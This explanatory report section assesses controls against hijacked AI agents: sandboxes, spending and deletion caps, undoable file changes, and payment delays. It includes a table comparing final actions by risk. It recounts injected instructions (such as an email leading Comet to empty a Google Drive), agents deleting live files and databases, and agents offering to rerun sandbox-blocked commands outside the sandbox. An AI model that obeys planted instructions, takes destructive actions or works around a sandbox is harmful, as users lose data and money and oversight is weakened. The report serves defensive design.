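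Brodt and colleagues judge that sandboxes make agents less useful, and Zhong and colleagues' reports support this. In 41 of them, a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work or too loose to prevent the harm. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary tests and builds. When a sandbox makes a command fail, several coding agents offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, which brings back the approval request the sandbox was supposed to replace. Users who see this offer often enough may turn the sandbox off.

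### Setting hard caps

A hard cap is a limit that ordinary code enforces, such as a maximum payment, a fixed list of recipients or a maximum number of deletions in an hour. It works without detecting an attack and without human supervision. In Louck and colleagues' payment tests, a list of permitted payees would have stopped every redirected payment.

The developer needs to cap an agent's total spending over a day or a month, as well as the amount of each payment. An agent that may spend up to $150 per payment, with no limit on the number of payments, can spend $15,000 in 100 payments.

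Deletions are harder to limit by number. A cap of 1,000 files would have prevented most of the damage when Claude Code deleted tens of thousands of files from a live project. But PocketOS lost its database in a single request, which such a cap would have allowed. Some individual deletions therefore need their own rule.

A cap can also replace repeated approvals. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, a user can approve a recurring action once, with a fixed recipient, a limit on the amount, a maximum number of uses and an expiry date. An office could approve monthly toner orders this way and receive no further requests unless an order fell outside those terms.

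An attacker can still take any amount below a spending cap, and the seller of the fake $3 licence key may have set the price low for that reason. A cap keeps each victim's loss small, but the attacker could make a good profit if enough agents paid.

### Delaying and reversing actions

Undoing an action is useful when every check before it has failed. Zhong and colleagues studied how well people recovered from the damage agents had done to their files. Where the outcome was known, the damage was easy to repair in 31% of cases, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was at least partly permanent in 40%. People probably report serious losses more often than minor ones, so the true share of permanent harm may be lower.

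The user also has to notice the problem in time. Among cases where this was known, the user noticed at once in 83%, noticed later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%, where a security researcher reported the problem. The 8% figure is probably too low, because undiscovered cases aren't reported.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent work as usual but leaves the real files unchanged until the user accepts the agent's changes. The agent can see what each command changed and return to an earlier state. It can't accept the changes itself, so an attacker who controls the agent can't make a deletion permanent.

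In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents did as well with YoloFS as without it, with fewer interruptions for users.

This improves on ordinary confirmation because the user decides after seeing what happened, instead of having to predict the effects from a command. But the user still has to read the list of changes, and people may come to accept it by habit too. Zhong and colleagues don't test how carefully people review the list.

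YoloFS also covers only files on the user's own computer. It can't restore a cloud database or recall an email. It also can't undo the theft of a password, so it asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files, while letting the agent make most changes freely.

Payments can also include a delay. A bank that holds an unusual transfer for a day gives the customer time to cancel it, but also makes honest payees wait. A cryptocurrency wallet could do the same before paying a new address, though the wait has to come before the network confirms the transfer.

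### Where a check at the last step works

The table compares five final actions that a hijacked agent might take.

| Final action | Can a person or program recognise the danger beforehand? | Can a cap limit it? | Can anyone reverse it? | Who usually bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Often not, because a routine command can run harmful code | Only indirectly, through a sandbox | File changes, often; stolen data, no | The user, and anyone the code reaches next |
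| Deleting data | Usually, though not always whether the owner still needs the data | Yes, by number and location | Yes, if a copy exists outside the agent's reach | The owner of the data |
| Paying by card | The amount and payee, yes; a misleading offer, often not | Yes, by amount, payee and total | Often, through a refund or chargeback | The card issuer or merchant if unauthorised, otherwise usually the buyer |
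| Sending cryptocurrency | The amount and address, yes; the address's owner, often not | Yes, by amount, address and total | No, unless the recipient returns it | The wallet's owner |
| Accepting terms | The click, yes; the obligations, only by reading them | Only by limiting which contracts the agent may accept | Sometimes, by cancelling or under contract law | Usually the user, if the contract is binding |

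A check at the last step is strongest for a cryptocurrency transfer, because the request contains everything the check needs. Ordinary code can compare the address with a list and the amount with a limit. The check is also essential, since the owner has no reliable way to recover the money afterwards. Card payments are just as easy to cap, and a bank may reverse those that get through.

Neither check helps much once a false claim has led the agent to choose the wrong product, as in the shopping tests. In *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, the US law firm Sheppard Mullin expects disputes in which the customer calls a charge unauthorised while the bank and merchant treat it as a valid purchase by the customer's agent. The firm suggests companies will be in a stronger position if they can show which instruction the agent followed. Such a record would help settle who pays but wouldn't prevent the purchase.

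For deletion, being able to undo the action matters more than having the user approve it. People are fairly good at spotting destructive commands, and players of the browser game missed only 11.7% of the obvious ones. But the email that led Comet to clear out a Google Drive asked for ordinary tidying, and a user might well have approved a request to move loose files to the trash. Because the files went to the trash, they could be recovered. A cap on deletions is still useful for data that would take days to restore.

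Checking a command just before it runs is often too late to stop malicious code from doing harm. The harness can't inspect anything after the command, and the harm depends on what the program does next. A user asked to approve the command therefore has to predict something they can't see. In the game, players approved 52.5% of harmful requests that ran through a familiar project command, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run an attacker's code. The sandbox has to be in place before the command runs, with no valuable passwords inside it.

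Accepting terms is the hardest action to control with a cap. A limit of one contract a month would still allow a contract with an unlimited indemnity, and a spending limit doesn't apply when the agent pays nothing. The developer could require a person to accept all terms, or let the agent accept terms only from companies on an approved list. Sheppard Mullin also advises merchants to check that a human is agreeing, or that the user has expressly authorised the agent to agree. Someone who controls only the agent can't switch off a check on the merchant's side, but that check offers no protection if the merchant planted the instruction.

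In most rows of the table, the user bears the loss but often can't add a cap or an undo function to someone else's product. AWS's bulletin advises customers to choose suitable controls under "shared responsibility", but they can choose only from the controls a product offers. When a card is used without authorisation, the issuer or the merchant usually pays, so both have a reason to build better checks. The developer of an agent that deletes a customer's files has less reason to build them, unless customers demand it or a court makes the developer pay.
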